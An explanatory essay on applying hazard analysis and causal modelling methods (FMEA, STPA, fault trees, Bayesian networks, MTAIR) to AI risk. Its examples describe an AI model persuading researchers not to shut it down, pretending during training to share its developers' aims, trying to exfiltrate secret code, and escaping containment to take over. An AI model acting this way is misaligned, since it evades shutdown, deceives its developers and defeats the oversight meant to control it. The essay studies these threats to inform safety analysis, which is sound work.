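A team doing hazard analysis starts with a description of an actual or planned system and asks the same questions about every item in it. If an AI developer's release procedure has 12 steps, the team has to consider how each one could go wrong, including mundane steps that a team writing exploratory scenarios would probably leave out. Scenario writers have no such list to work through and stop when they run out of ideas. But hazard analysis can only examine what the description contains.

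Four common methods divide a system in different ways. A fishbone diagram divides it into categories of cause, and failure mode and effects analysis divides it into components or steps. A hazard and operability study divides it into processes, and system-theoretic process analysis divides it into commands and the feedback on them.

### Fishbone diagrams

To draw a fishbone diagram, a team writes an unwanted event at the head of a fish and adds a bone for each broad category of cause, such as equipment, people, methods or management. Within each category, the team keeps asking "why?" or "how might that occur?" until the answers stop being useful. Koessler and Schuett cite an aviation example in which the event is a tyre failure. The team writes "mismatched tyres" under equipment, and beneath it notes that the tyres were mismatched because someone replaced an old one with a newer version.

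Koessler and Schuett suggest that AI companies draw such a diagram before testing a model that can act on its own. The event would be the model avoiding shutdown, and the bones could be the model's abilities, the researchers and the test procedure. Under "researchers", the team might write that the model persuades someone not to switch it off, and under "procedure", that nobody is watching during shift changes.

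The method is quick, but the diagram can't show causes that reinforce one another. If one company shortens its safety tests because a rival did, and the rival then shortens its own again, the causes form a loop, which can't be drawn as a bone on the diagram. A team that forgets a category also misses every cause in it. If people have already thought about a problem for years, asking "why?" may only reorganize what they know.

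### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) runs in the opposite direction, from a part to the consequences of its failure. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe the usual procedure. Analysts list the functions of a component, or the steps of a process, and then the ways in which each can fail, called failure modes. They score each failure mode from 1 to 10 on three scales: the severity of its effect (S), how likely its cause is to occur (O), and how hard it is to detect (D). Multiplying the scores gives a risk priority number:

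RPN = S × O × D

Suppose a filter is meant to remove private information from a model's training text. One failure mode is that the filter misses some medical records, which the model later repeats to strangers. If the analysts score this failure mode 7 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 6 for detection, its risk priority number is 7 × 5 × 6 = 210.

FMEA's risk priority number helps a team decide what to fix first, but it isn't a probability, and it can give a misleading order. A catastrophic failure that almost never happens might score 10 × 1 × 8 = 80, while a frequent nuisance scores 3 × 9 × 4 = 108, so a team working down the list would fix the nuisance first. FMEA also takes one failure at a time, so analysts tend to miss accidents that need two failures together and accidents that happen when every part works as designed.

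### HAZOP

Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) for process plants. A team divides the plant into sections and writes down what each is supposed to do (its design intent). It then applies a fixed list of guide words, such as "more", "less" and "none", to each section's important quantities. For every resulting deviation that makes sense, the team records possible causes, consequences and existing safeguards.

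Here are three guide words applied to a pipe that should carry a set flow of coolant, and to a software company's rule that a person must review all code written by AI:

| Guide word | Coolant pipe | Review of code written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| More | A faulty controller opens the valve too far | AI agents submit more code than the reviewers can read |
| Less | The pump weakens | Reviewers read the agent's summary and skim the code |
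| None | Someone leaves a valve closed after maintenance | An engineer uses an emergency procedure to skip the review |

The guide words prompt people to consider deviations they would otherwise dismiss. But a deviation is a departure from the design intent, so a team may overlook a danger in the intent itself. If the rule exempts research code from review, following it still leaves that code unread. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, decided against using HAZOP in their study of AI developers. They argue that it assumes well-defined processes with a clear intent, and doesn't allow for an adversary.

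### System-theoretic process analysis

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to examine how accidents can happen when nothing breaks. STPA treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, a team or a program, sends commands to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller uses this feedback to form a process model, which is its understanding of the process. If the model is wrong or out of date, even a competent controller can give a dangerous command.

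The analysis has four steps:

1. The analysts choose the losses to prevent and identify the states of the system that could lead to them. (STPA handbooks call these states "hazards", a narrower use of the word than "a source of possible harm".)
2. They draw the control structure, showing who commands whom and what feedback comes back.
3. They examine each command, or "control action", for ways in which it could be unsafe.
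4. They work out how each unsafe control action could come about, and how a correct command might fail to take effect.

In an invented example, analysts study an AI developer's decision to release a model. They want to prevent two losses: economic damage of $10 billion or more outside the company, and permanent loss of the company's control over the model. They identify one dangerous state, in which customers have access to a model whose safeguards are too weak for its abilities. They then reverse it to get a safety constraint, which is that customers must never have such access, and that if they do, the company must notice and end it.

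The control structure has three levels:

| Controller | Process it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Release committee and deployment team | Sets the launch date, approves withdrawal of a model | Committee reports, sales forecasts |
| Release committee | Deployment team | Holds a model back, lifts the hold | Results from the evaluation team |
| Deployment team | The public service | Opens, limits or withdraws access | Usage records, reports of misuse |

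The analysts now take one control action, the committee's order to hold a model back, and go through the four ways in which it could be unsafe:

| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give the command | The committee allows the release although tests have found a dangerous ability |
| The controller gives the command | The committee holds back a new model that would have replaced a more dangerous one already in use |
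| The controller gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order | The committee orders the hold after customers have downloaded the model |
| The controller stops the command too soon or continues it too long | The committee lifts the hold before the product is in its final form |

Someone brainstorming about reckless releases might well miss the second row, in which caution causes the danger.

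For each row, the analysts trace possible causes around the loop. The committee might misjudge accurate test results, or receive results that are late or wrong. The deployment team might not carry out a correct order, or might carry it out without the expected effect, for instance because a partner company keeps the model running. Following the last row of the table and out-of-date feedback leads to this risk scenario:

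> In March 2028 the evaluation team finds that a new model can't discover serious flaws in grid-control software. The release committee lifts its hold, and the chief executive sets the launch for May. In April engineers connect the model to a tool for running and inspecting programs. Company rules require tests for a new model but not for a new tool, so nobody repeats them. With the tool, the model can find such flaws. After the launch, a criminal group without state backing uses it to find one. The deployment team notices the group's requests after six days and asks to withdraw the model, but the chief executive takes three more days to approve this. By then the group has what it needs, and it enters several operators' networks, cuts power to a large region and causes direct economic losses of $12 billion.

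The danger came from a slow approval and a gap between two rules, even though the tests were accurate, the committee followed the rules and the deployment team spotted the misuse. The company could close the gap by reinstating the hold whenever engineers add a tool. An organiser could ask experts for the probability of separate steps, such as a change after the last test adding a dangerous ability.

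STPA does not provide probabilities, and analysts may end up with hundreds of scenarios that vary widely in importance. It also takes a long time to learn and apply. Koessler and Schuett wrote in 2023 that STPA had no standardised approach, but the engineering body SAE International published a standard in March 2025. The two researchers also report a dispute over whether STPA reveals more causes than older methods or just different ones. They encourage companies to start with simpler diagrams and keep STPA for complex problems.

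### Applications to AI

In a 2022 study, Rismani and colleagues examined whether people in the industry would want such methods. They interviewed 30 practitioners from six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, and asked for their first impressions of FMEA and STPA. The researchers concluded that both methods could bring structure to assessments that were often disjointed and inconsistent, but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace. These first impressions are useful evidence about adoption, but they can't establish whether either method finds important risks.

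A year later, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, tried both methods on systems that generate images from text. They drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who built or evaluated such systems. They then applied each method to three stages: preparing the training data, combining the image model with filters in a product, and an artist's use of that product. Each analysis took the lead researcher 10 to 12 hours.

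In the FMEA of the training data, the researchers examined six filtering steps and identified 22 failure modes, 12 of them with clear social or ethical implications. One was that a filter meant to remove text in other languages might also remove new English words. Such words often come from marginalised groups, so the finished system might work poorly for artists from those groups. The researchers had not seen this problem discussed before.

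The STPA of the same stage identified 22 unsafe control actions. Some repeated what the FMEA had found, but others concerned relations between teams. For example, the team responsible for ethical requirements might deliver them too late for the engineers to build the filters. An analyst who examined only the filters would have no reason to record this delay.

The same researcher led both analyses and could have carried ideas from one to the other, which weakens the comparison. No one on the team had ten or more years of experience in safety engineering, and they describe the results as illustrations. The study shows that people without detailed knowledge of a model can produce specific, checkable concerns in a couple of working days, but it can't show how many of those concerns would lead to harm.

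Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to a more dangerous setting, in which an AI agent does research inside the company that built it and might try to send out secret code. The setting came from an existing sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Mylius focused on one loss, the theft of intellectual property, and worked out scenarios for four unsafe control actions.

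In one scenario, the security team detects an attempted theft while the company is under pressure to finish an important project. The team lacks the authority to insist on a shutdown, so it settles for closer monitoring, and the theft succeeds. Testing the model alone would not reveal this problem, because it comes from how authority is divided within the company.

Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss, but acknowledges that other systematic methods might identify them too. No comparison group worked on the same problem without STPA. The demonstration also began with a list of 18 dangerous states, assumed to come from an earlier threat-modelling exercise, so STPA helped to explain how known kinds of disaster could happen but was not used to identify those kinds.

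To illustrate the effort involved, Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. According to Google, finding the defects they identified earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot examined the reliability of online services, where the engineers could compare their findings with past incidents, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes.

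Carlucci's team analysed an imaginary but typical AI developer, which they reconstructed from public documents. Its coding agents can change the company's own software. In one unsafe control action the team identified, safety staff stop an agent only after it has produced harmful output, because approval took too long or the warning sat in a queue. A language model drafted about 250 scenarios for the STPA, and a second instance grouped them into about 30 types. The researchers warn that using the model may have skewed which scenarios they considered.

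They also used a related method to look for gaps in the control structure that developers publicly describe. They found a named role with authority to expand a model's internal deployment before a full audit, but none with authority to reduce it. A company may have such a person without saying so. Still, the finding matters for the invented release committee, because an analyst can't examine how a hold might fail without knowing who can order one.

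A third method, the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), covers gradual decline, which STPA tends to miss. Over several months, staff might grant more exceptions to access rules, delete alarms that have never caught anything, and leave the number of reviewers unchanged while agents write more code. Each decision is reasonable, and the control structure on paper stays the same, but the controls all weaken together. Carlucci and colleagues derived this pattern from documents, and confirming it would require watching how a company actually works.

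The researchers also acknowledge that other analysts with the same documents would probably draw a different control structure and list different hazards. An expert panel's probabilities would therefore depend partly on which team prepared its scenarios. The researchers declined to rank their findings by likelihood or severity, arguing that estimates based only on public information would seem more precise than they were.

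### The objection that a model has no parts list

The main objection to using these methods for AI is that engineers designed them for systems with known parts and functions. An analyst who studies a power grid can list its generators, transformers and breakers, find out how often each fails, and combine the rates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the grid with a neural network, which consists of billions of numbers that training has adjusted together. Researchers can't yet divide a network into components with separate, understandable functions.

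A general-purpose model also has no fixed function, which makes FMEA and HAZOP hard to apply even if the analysts treat the whole model as one component. Suppose its function is to follow a user's instructions. A model that writes a convincing fraudulent email for a criminal has then performed its function, so this outcome wouldn't appear among its failure modes. The analysts could add "must not help criminals" to the function, but they would then need a list of everything the model must not do, which is what they hoped the method would help them produce.

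The system may also change after the analysis. Developers retrain models and give them new tools, and Wisakanto and colleagues expect advanced systems to discover new failure modes on their own. They compare this to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. A model that worked against its operators might also look for the inspection least likely to catch it, unlike a worn valve.

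Koessler and Schuett left most methods for hardware reliability out of their recommendations, partly because these methods may not suit systems as complex as AI. They would reconsider if hardware became more important to safety, for instance if developers built controls into chips. The objection would be much weaker for a chip, because its parts are specified.

### Starting from what a model can do

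Wisakanto's team respond with an "aspect-oriented hazard analysis", which starts from aspects of an AI system instead of its components. Important aspects include capabilities, such as planning; domain knowledge, such as electrical engineering; and affordances, which are what the system's surroundings allow it to do, such as running programs or sending messages. Assessors use a taxonomy of these aspects to search for hazards, then trace how each hazard could lead to harm in society.

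For example, a model that can plan, run programs and describe how grid-control software works might help someone attack a grid. If the developer removes its ability to run programs, attacking the grid this way becomes harder, even though the model can still describe the software. In the hypothetical release decision, engineers added an affordance after the last test. An assessor who listed affordances separately would have had a reason to test again.

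Assessors can observe many capabilities from outside, so they don't need to read the network's internal structure. But they may miss an ability that their tests fail to bring out, and the taxonomy, like any list of categories, may be incomplete. Wisakanto and colleagues describe the search as sampling the space of possible hazards, so it isn't guaranteed to find them all.

Unlike STPA, the framework also quantifies hazards. Assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands, for instance by order of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 would be much more informative than "unlikely", without the false precision of 0.43%.

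Multiplying broad probability bands can produce a range too wide to support a decision. Suppose a scenario has three steps, and an expert gives each a probability between 1% and 10%, assuming the earlier steps have happened. The probability of all three is then between one in a million and one in a thousand. A regulator might accept the lower figure but reject the upper one, so in such cases the bands only show which step needs better evidence.

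### Analysing the organisation around the model

Another reply is to accept that the model is unreadable and analyse what surrounds it. Mylius points out that dangers also arise from events and interactions in the system where a company uses the model. That system includes filters, monitors, reviewers, managers and emergency procedures, most of which do have specified functions. An analyst can find out who may withdraw a model and how long approval takes without understanding the model's internals.

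The reply is convincing for failures of control. Many risk scenarios include a point at which a company could still prevent the harm, and analysing the organisation can reveal why it might not. This analysis also helps when the model's behaviour is uncertain, because analysts can assume the worst and check whether the controls would still work.

Part-by-part hazard analysis doesn't cover whole scenarios. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, it can't withdraw the copies, and other people hold most of the relevant controls. Carlucci and colleagues drew their system boundary around the company to keep the analysis manageable, so deaths and other damage to society lay outside it. An analyst could draw a larger control structure that includes regulators, cloud providers and grid operators, but many of its links would be informal or missing.

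The line between the model and the organisation also blurs as companies give more work to AI. Carlucci's team describe agents whose code gradually becomes the standard for judging later code, and reviewers who read an agent's explanation before they check its work. In both cases the unreadable part of the system influences the people and tests meant to control it. A diagram that shows a reviewer as an independent check would then be wrong, even if the company's rules still described the job that way.

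It therefore helps anyone who wants probabilities to ask separately how likely a model is to do something dangerous and how likely the company is to stop it in time. STPA mostly helps with the second question, and a company can collect evidence on it by running unannounced drills and timing how long its staff take to shut a model down. Answering the first would require good tests of how a model tends to behave, and Carlucci and colleagues consider existing tests too immature to supply reliable figures.

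## Building a causal model with experts

A domain model adds to a list of problems by showing which way each influence runs, which causes have to act together, and where someone could block the path to harm. Suppose a hazard analysis of an AI company lists weak monitoring and untested tools. The list doesn't show whether either problem could lead to a disaster alone or whether it would take both. It also doesn't show that commercial pressure may lie behind both, or which safeguard would still help if another failed.

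### Six forms of model

The common forms of causal model differ in how much their makers have to settle before they can finish one. This table runs roughly from the least demanding to the most:

| Form | What its makers have to settle |
|---|---|
| Causal map | Which factors affect which |
| Bow-tie diagram | One central event, its causes and consequences, and the barriers on each side of it |
| Fault tree | Which combinations of causes are enough to produce an unwanted event |
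| Event tree | What may follow a first event, in what order, and with which possible outcomes |
| Influence diagram | Which decisions people could take, and which uncertain events each decision affects |
| Bayesian network | The probability of each variable, for every combination of the variables that directly affect it |

A causal map is quicker to draw than a large Bayesian network, which may take months to build. But the map is hard to prove wrong, while the network contains hundreds of definite claims that critics can challenge.

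The order is only approximate. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) describes an influence diagram as a Bayesian network with decisions added, which would put influence diagrams last. But people often draw influence diagrams without any probabilities, while a Bayesian network needs all of its probabilities to be complete.

A full bow-tie diagram has a fault tree on the left and an event tree on the right, but a team can sketch a simpler version without working out the logic of either tree. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, the central event is people losing control of a powerful AI agent. One cause on the left is that the agent only pretended to share its developers' aims during training, and a barrier against this is testing designed to provoke bad behaviour. On the right, the agent acquires resources, which an internationally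 coordinated shutdown is meant to prevent.

Their event tree starts when a company releases a model that can devise convincing phishing schemes. Its branches depend on whether anyone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method and, if they don't, whether the attackers get into critical infrastructure. The endings range from a minor disruption to a widespread power failure. An event tree suits a risk in which the order of events matters, but n yes-or-no questions can produce up to 2ⁿ endings, or 1,024 for ten questions.

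### One risk drawn three ways

The invented release decision from the hazard analysis makes a small example. The company wants to prevent a criminal group from using its model to find a serious flaw in grid-control software. A causal map of the risk might look like this:

```
        Pressure to launch early <-------+
            |               |            |
            v               v            | reduces
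     Untested new tool   Slow approval   |
            |            of withdrawal   |
            v               |            |
     Model can find flaws   |            |
            |               |            |
            +-------+-------+            |
                    v                    |
          Criminals get a flaw --> Public outcry
```

The map shows that pressure contributes to two separate problems. It also contains a loop, because a public outcry would make managers more cautious about the next launch. But a reader can't tell from the map whether the criminals need both a capable model and a slow company or only one of these, and can't calculate anything from it.

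A fault tree answers the question about combinations. This one adds some further causes and an invented probability for each:

```
Criminals get a flaw                          [AND]
|-- The model can find such flaws             [OR]
|   |-- Tests missed the ability               10%
|   `-- Engineers added a tool after testing   20%
|-- A criminal group tries                     50%
`-- The company stops the group too late      [OR]
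    |-- Monitoring misses the requests         30%
    `-- Approval to withdraw takes too long    40%
```

At an AND gate, everything directly below has to happen. At an OR gate, any one event is enough. The rules for two events A and B are:

AND: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

OR: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The subtraction in the OR rule prevents double-counting of cases in which both events happen. If the events are independent, P(B given A) is P(B), and the probability that at least one of several events happens is 1 minus the probability that none does. The probability that the model can find flaws is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%, and the probability that the company acts too late is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 58%. The probability of the event at the top is 0.28 × 0.5 × 0.58, or about 8.1%.

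Analysts can also use the tree to see where to intervene. They look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that produce the top event. This tree has four, each combining an attempt by criminals with one cause from each OR gate. If the company repeated its tests perfectly after every new tool, the probability would fall to 2.9%. If approval were always prompt instead, it would fall only to 4.2%.

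However, the pressure to launch has disappeared from the tree, and the loop with it. A Bayesian network can bring the pressure back. Suppose there is a 50% chance that pressure is high, and that it affects two of the causes:

| Event | If pressure is high | If pressure is low |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers add a tool after testing | 35% | 5% |
| Approval to withdraw takes too long | 70% | 10% |

The averages are still 20% and 40%, and nothing else has changed. But the two failures now tend to occur together, so the probability of the top event rises to about 9.5% (16.4% under high pressure and 2.7% under low pressure). Dependence between steps can have a much larger effect than this, as later examples show.

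A Bayesian network also lets analysts reason backwards from evidence. If investigators learn that engineers added a tool after testing, the probability that pressure was high rises from 50% to 87.5%, because engineers do this seven times as often under high pressure. The probability of slow approval then rises from 40% to 62.5%, even though the investigators have learned nothing directly about approvals.

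The price is a great many numbers. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten causes needs 1,024, so modellers leave out many arrows that they would happily draw on a causal map. They also can't include a loop, because no variable in the network may be its own cause. To include the public outcry, they would need one variable for pressure at this launch and another for pressure at the next.

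### How much depends on the gates

A long series of AND gates tends to give a low probability even when no step looks especially unlikely. Ten steps at 80% each, for example, multiply to about 11%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, used such a series to forecast AI that could do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They gave each step a probability between 16% and 95%, assuming the earlier steps had happened, and the product was 0.4%. The multiplication is correct, so a critic would have to argue that some steps were unnecessary or that the forecasters had overlooked ways around them.

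Adding inputs to an OR gate raises the probability of its output. A *Research Proposal* for automating AI risk models gives the example of several areas, such as technical safety and international governance, that each have an independent 10% chance of failing disastrously. The probability of at least one failure is 27.1% with three areas and 41.0% with five. Each new area adds less than the one before, from 10 percentage points for the first to 6.6 for the fifth, although the proposal calls this growth exponential.

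People who disagree about AI risk may therefore be disagreeing about which gates a model should use. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote an influential argument that power-seeking AI systems could cause an existential catastrophe. All of its premises must hold for the catastrophe to happen, so humanity survives if any one of them fails. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turned the argument into an interactive model. People who discussed it thought that this structure favoured optimism, because one could also argue that humanity has to survive every one of several dangers. They recommended balancing the two structures rather than simply switching to the pessimistic one.

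### Getting a model out of experts

Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, advise interviewers to ask machine learning researchers about the limitations of the methods they use every day. They advise against asking which milestones lie on the way to human-level AI, because that is outside the researchers' expertise. If a researcher complains that a method needs far too many examples, the interviewer can turn this into a milestone, "learns from few examples". Interviews take so long that the sample is usually small, so Cremer and Whittlestone suggest a follow-up survey to check which milestones a larger group accepts.

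Modellers can also work from written arguments. This takes none of the experts' time, and critics can check each arrow in the diagram against the text. But writers often leave steps out, and whoever draws the diagram has to guess what they meant. A model made this way also omits the views of experts who haven't published them, including most of those who think a risk is too far-fetched to write about.

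In group mapping, experts draw a causal map together at a workshop. The facilitator first has to define what an arrow means, since "progress on A helps with B" is a much weaker claim than "B is impossible without A". The participants then argue about each connection, which makes them state assumptions they might otherwise keep to themselves. Cremer and Whittlestone propose a vote where the participants can't agree.

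They also suggest an alternative in which each expert draws a map alone before the group builds a common one in a mediated discussion. That seems safer, because if a senior person draws the first version on a whiteboard, the others will probably correct its details without questioning the overall approach.

Merging individual maps is harder than it sounds. Suppose three experts each draw two arrows:

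| Expert | First arrow | Second arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | AI progress attracts investment | Investment increases competition |
| Ben | Investment increases competition | Competition speeds up AI progress |
| Clara | Competition speeds up AI progress | AI progress attracts investment |

Each arrow has two votes out of three, so a majority vote keeps all of them. The merged map then contains a cycle that no expert drew. The cycle may well be real, but no expert has claimed that it is. It would also have to be removed before the map could become a Bayesian network, which can't contain cycles. A mediator should therefore ask the experts whether they accept the merged map as a whole.

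People who did not build the model should then review it. Builders tend to notice a misplaced arrow but overlook a missing branch, because they chose which branches to include. Reviewers can help most if the organisers ask them to describe a way the harm could happen that the diagram doesn't show.

### Barrett and Baum's paths to catastrophe

Barrett and Baum built their model from published arguments. It covers an artificial superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects, that gains enough power to dominate the world and then causes a global catastrophe. They consider only a superintelligence that develops from a "seed AI", a system that can create successively more intelligent versions of itself. At the top of their fault tree, an AND gate joins six conditions:

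1. It is possible for a seed AI to become superintelligent.
2. People build a seed AI.
3. Containment fails.
4. People try to make the AI's goals safe and fail, or don't try.
5. The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting on unsafe goals.

The list is useful even without probabilities. This kind of catastrophe requires all six conditions, so preventing any one of them would prevent it. Sceptics can also use the list to identify exactly where they disagree. For example, someone who thinks that a sufficiently intelligent mind would become cooperative rejects the fifth condition but can still accept the rest.

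Lower down, the tree gives more detail on three of these conditions: people build a seed AI, containment fails, and people fail to make the AI's goals safe. People might build a seed AI by copying a human brain in software, by designing something new, or in some other way. Many branches include such a catch-all, like Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category. The catch-alls have become more important since 2017 because the tree has a whole branch for copying a brain but none for language models trained on huge amounts of text. An analyst today would have to fit those under a general heading.

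Barrett and Baum also confuse an OR gate with an AND gate, which is easy to do. They first write that containment fails if the limits on the AI's self-improvement fail *or* if the containment of the resulting superintelligence fails. They then restate this as the AI becoming superintelligent *and* escaping containment. The second version seems right, because if the limits hold there is no superintelligence to contain. A programmer who coded the first version would overestimate the risk.

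Barrett and Baum say they don't know which gate to use in one part of the tree. Developers might build four kinds of safety measure into a seed AI before launch: safe goals, goals that stay the same as the AI improves, openness to correction, and other measures. It isn't clear whether any one kind would be enough or whether developers would need all four, so Barrett and Baum mark the gate "AND/OR?" and suggest giving a probability to each possibility.

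Their paper contains no numbers, but an example shows how much this gate could matter. Suppose each of the four kinds of measure has an independent 50% chance of failing. If any one is enough for safety, safety fails only when all four fail, with probability 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If developers need all four, the probability of failure is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. More careful estimates for the individual measures would do little to narrow that gap, so researchers would first have to find out how the measures work together.

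The model also includes five kinds of intervention, such as boards that review risky research, with arrows to the events each might affect. One intervention, encouraging safety research, has 30 arrows, because the tree distinguishes three approaches to making an AI's goals safe, five ways each could fail, and two periods in which it could fail. Barrett and Baum drew the arrows separately because the research might help much more in some cases than in others, so quantifying this intervention would take 30 judgements about its effect. Barrett and Baum left the numbers for later because they thought estimating them rigorously would take much more research.

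The paper's acknowledgements list 11 named people and two anonymous reviewers who commented on a draft. Several of the 11 had written the arguments in the tree, including Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, whose survey supplied most of the interventions. Such reviewers can judge very well whether a diagram represents their arguments faithfully, but they are probably less likely to notice a missing path that nobody in their field had considered.

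### Maps that give early warning

Cremer and Whittlestone use causal maps to decide which developments to watch, not to calculate a risk. Experts identify milestones on the way to some important event, draw arrows between milestones that depend on one another, and look for the ones that matter most to the rest. Cremer and Whittlestone call these early warning signs "canaries", after the birds that miners used to detect bad air. A canary may have many arrows leading out of it, or it may be a bottleneck that all later milestones depend on.

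One example is the use of AI to manipulate voters. The organisers would interview people who run online political campaigns, because these campaigners know what limits their influence. Campaigners might say that voters stop chatting once they realise they are talking to a program. Experts in language processing, child development and evolution would then map the abilities a program needs to hold a convincing conversation. If many of these abilities depended on recognising emotion in text, regulators could watch for progress in this skill.

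For their second illustration, they worked through the steps themselves. Cremer had interviewed 25 experts from fields including computer science, cognitive science and neuroscience about what prevented machine learning from reaching the level of an average adult. She and Whittlestone turned the answers into milestones, drew the arrows, and found three possible canaries:

- representing the separate features of a situation in a form that the system can recombine;
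- storing knowledge flexibly and reusing it;
- recognising things that aren't visible in a scene, such as a person's intentions.

The experts supplied the milestones, but Cremer and Whittlestone drew all the arrows and call the map "far from definitive". The choice of canaries depends entirely on the arrows, so the three canaries are the two researchers' hypotheses rather than findings of the 25-expert panel.

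Counting arrows is also fragile, because the count depends on how finely the map-makers divide the subject. If they split "mathematical reasoning" into algebra and geometry, every milestone that leads to it gains an arrow, even though nothing in the world has changed. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that later revisions to the map could turn an ordinary milestone into a canary. Bottlenecks are less sensitive to this, because a milestone that can't be bypassed remains a bottleneck however finely the later milestones are divided.

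Researchers can check some of the map's claims against later events. For example, the map places mathematical reasoning after the ability to form recombinable representations. AI systems have become far better at mathematics since 2021, so researchers could look for evidence that the supposed prerequisite came first. They would struggle to find it because no standard test measures that ability directly, and people can only use a map for warnings if they can observe its milestones.

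Cremer and Whittlestone would rather monitor too many "canaries", or early warning signs, than too few. They also warn that a good map of the obstacles to advanced AI could help developers overcome those obstacles. The method can only start once somebody has chosen an event of concern, so it depends on an earlier search for risks.

### MTAIR and the plan to add numbers

The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) began with a 2019 diagram by the researchers Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah that mapped the main disagreements about AI safety. The MTAIR team expanded this into a large model in Analytica, a program for building decision models. The team drew on an extensive literature review and discussions with experts, according to the summary report *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022).

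Different members built different parts of the model, and one of them worked on joining the parts. The model starts with developments such as faster hardware and competition between AI projects. These feed into questions about when AI will match human abilities, how quickly it will improve after that, and whether safety research will succeed. The model ends with two kinds of disaster. Either an AI system whose aims conflict with ours gains a decisive advantage over humanity, or people gradually lose control without any single system taking over.

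An arrow in the model means that information about one question should change the answer to another, whether or not one causes the other. This suits a map of a debate, where an analogy with human evolution may change what people expect of AI without affecting what AI does. But it makes the model less useful for finding safeguards, because blocking a factor helps only if it causes the harm.

The team planned to collect experts' probabilities after finishing the map. It was unusually cautious about this because experts don't always mean the same thing by a term. For example, researchers disagree about what a "mesa-optimizer" is (roughly, a trained system that pursues its own objective, which may differ from the one its developers intended). Asking whether mesa-optimizers will emerge is therefore likely to produce confused answers, and the answers may also be biased because people who aren't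 already worried about the problem often don't know the term.

The team planned to start elicitation with a sorting exercise borrowed from sociology and anthropology, before asking experts for any numbers. Each expert receives cards with terms from AI safety, groups them in whatever way seems useful, and explains the grouping while doing so. The expert can add missing terms, or copy a card that belongs in two groups. An interviewer asks what connects the cards and whether other people would agree. Comparing the results should show where experts think about the subject differently.

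Experts would then give probabilities, along with a measure of their confidence in them. The team also wanted to include "meta-uncertainties", such as the unreliability of long-term forecasts and the chance that the model was badly built. A user who thought such forecasts nearly worthless could then give the model's output less weight. The team considered combining specialists with skilled general forecasters, since someone good at proposing explanations may be poor at predicting events. The software would draw thousands of random samples from the probabilities and show how often each disaster occurred.

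Little of this seems to have happened. When the team described the plan in 2021, it had tried the sorting exercise only on its own members and had found no way to summarise the results except in long written discussions. The 2022 report describes software that "can incorporate" probability estimates, which doesn't mean it contains any from a panel of experts. The later *Research Proposal* credits MTAIR with quantifying uncertainty, but that appears to overstate the project's achievements.

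MTAIR's main product is therefore its conceptual model. Its makers wrote at the time that the model might turn out to be more useful than any estimates. They may be right, but MTAIR doesn't show whether a detailed model leads experts to give better probabilities, because the project did not carry out the part of its plan that would have tested this.

### Automating the work with language models

According to the same proposal, building MTAIR by hand was labour-intensive and the finished model was hard to update. It proposes *AMTAIR*, a system that uses language models to turn written arguments into Bayesian networks. Valentin Meyer built a working version for a master's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025).

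AMTAIR first uses a language model to identify which claims in a text influence which others. It gets the probabilities from the model in a separate step, so that a person can correct the structure before any numbers depend on it. The software then checks that the network has no loops and that the probabilities are consistent.

Carlsmith's argument was the main test. According to the proposal, a language model in preliminary experiments found the variables and causal relations in Carlsmith's work as accurately as people did by hand. This claim covers only one work, and the proposal was a request for about $200,000. Carlsmith's argument is also an easy case because he states his premises separately and gives each one a probability with reasons, as the thesis chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations* notes.

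A harder test was a paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on how present-day AI might contribute to existential risk, which describes several causal paths. Two people who had not developed the system also made networks by hand for this paper and for Carlsmith's argument. Meyer reports that the structures converged while the probabilities varied. Such variation is unsurprising, since one reader may take "likely" to mean 60% and another 85%. The result suggests that software can help with the structure, but that organisers should still ask experts for the probabilities.

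Meyer writes in the thesis's *Discussion* that when the system failed to determine whether one claim supported another, the text was often unclear. A model-maker could ask the writer about such passages, which might be a better use of the system than producing finished networks.

Language models have improved since 2025 and would probably make fewer mistakes now. But even a perfect extraction only reproduces what someone wrote, so it doesn't show whether the argument is sound or add a cause the writer overlooked. Having several people build a model together would help more with missing causes, but the project's roadmap, *From Prototype to Platform*, still listed a place to do this as a future aim.

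### One shared model or several

MTAIR combined many views into one model, partly because building even one took so long. If software can make a rough network from each expert's writing in an afternoon, organisers would have time to build a separate model for each expert.

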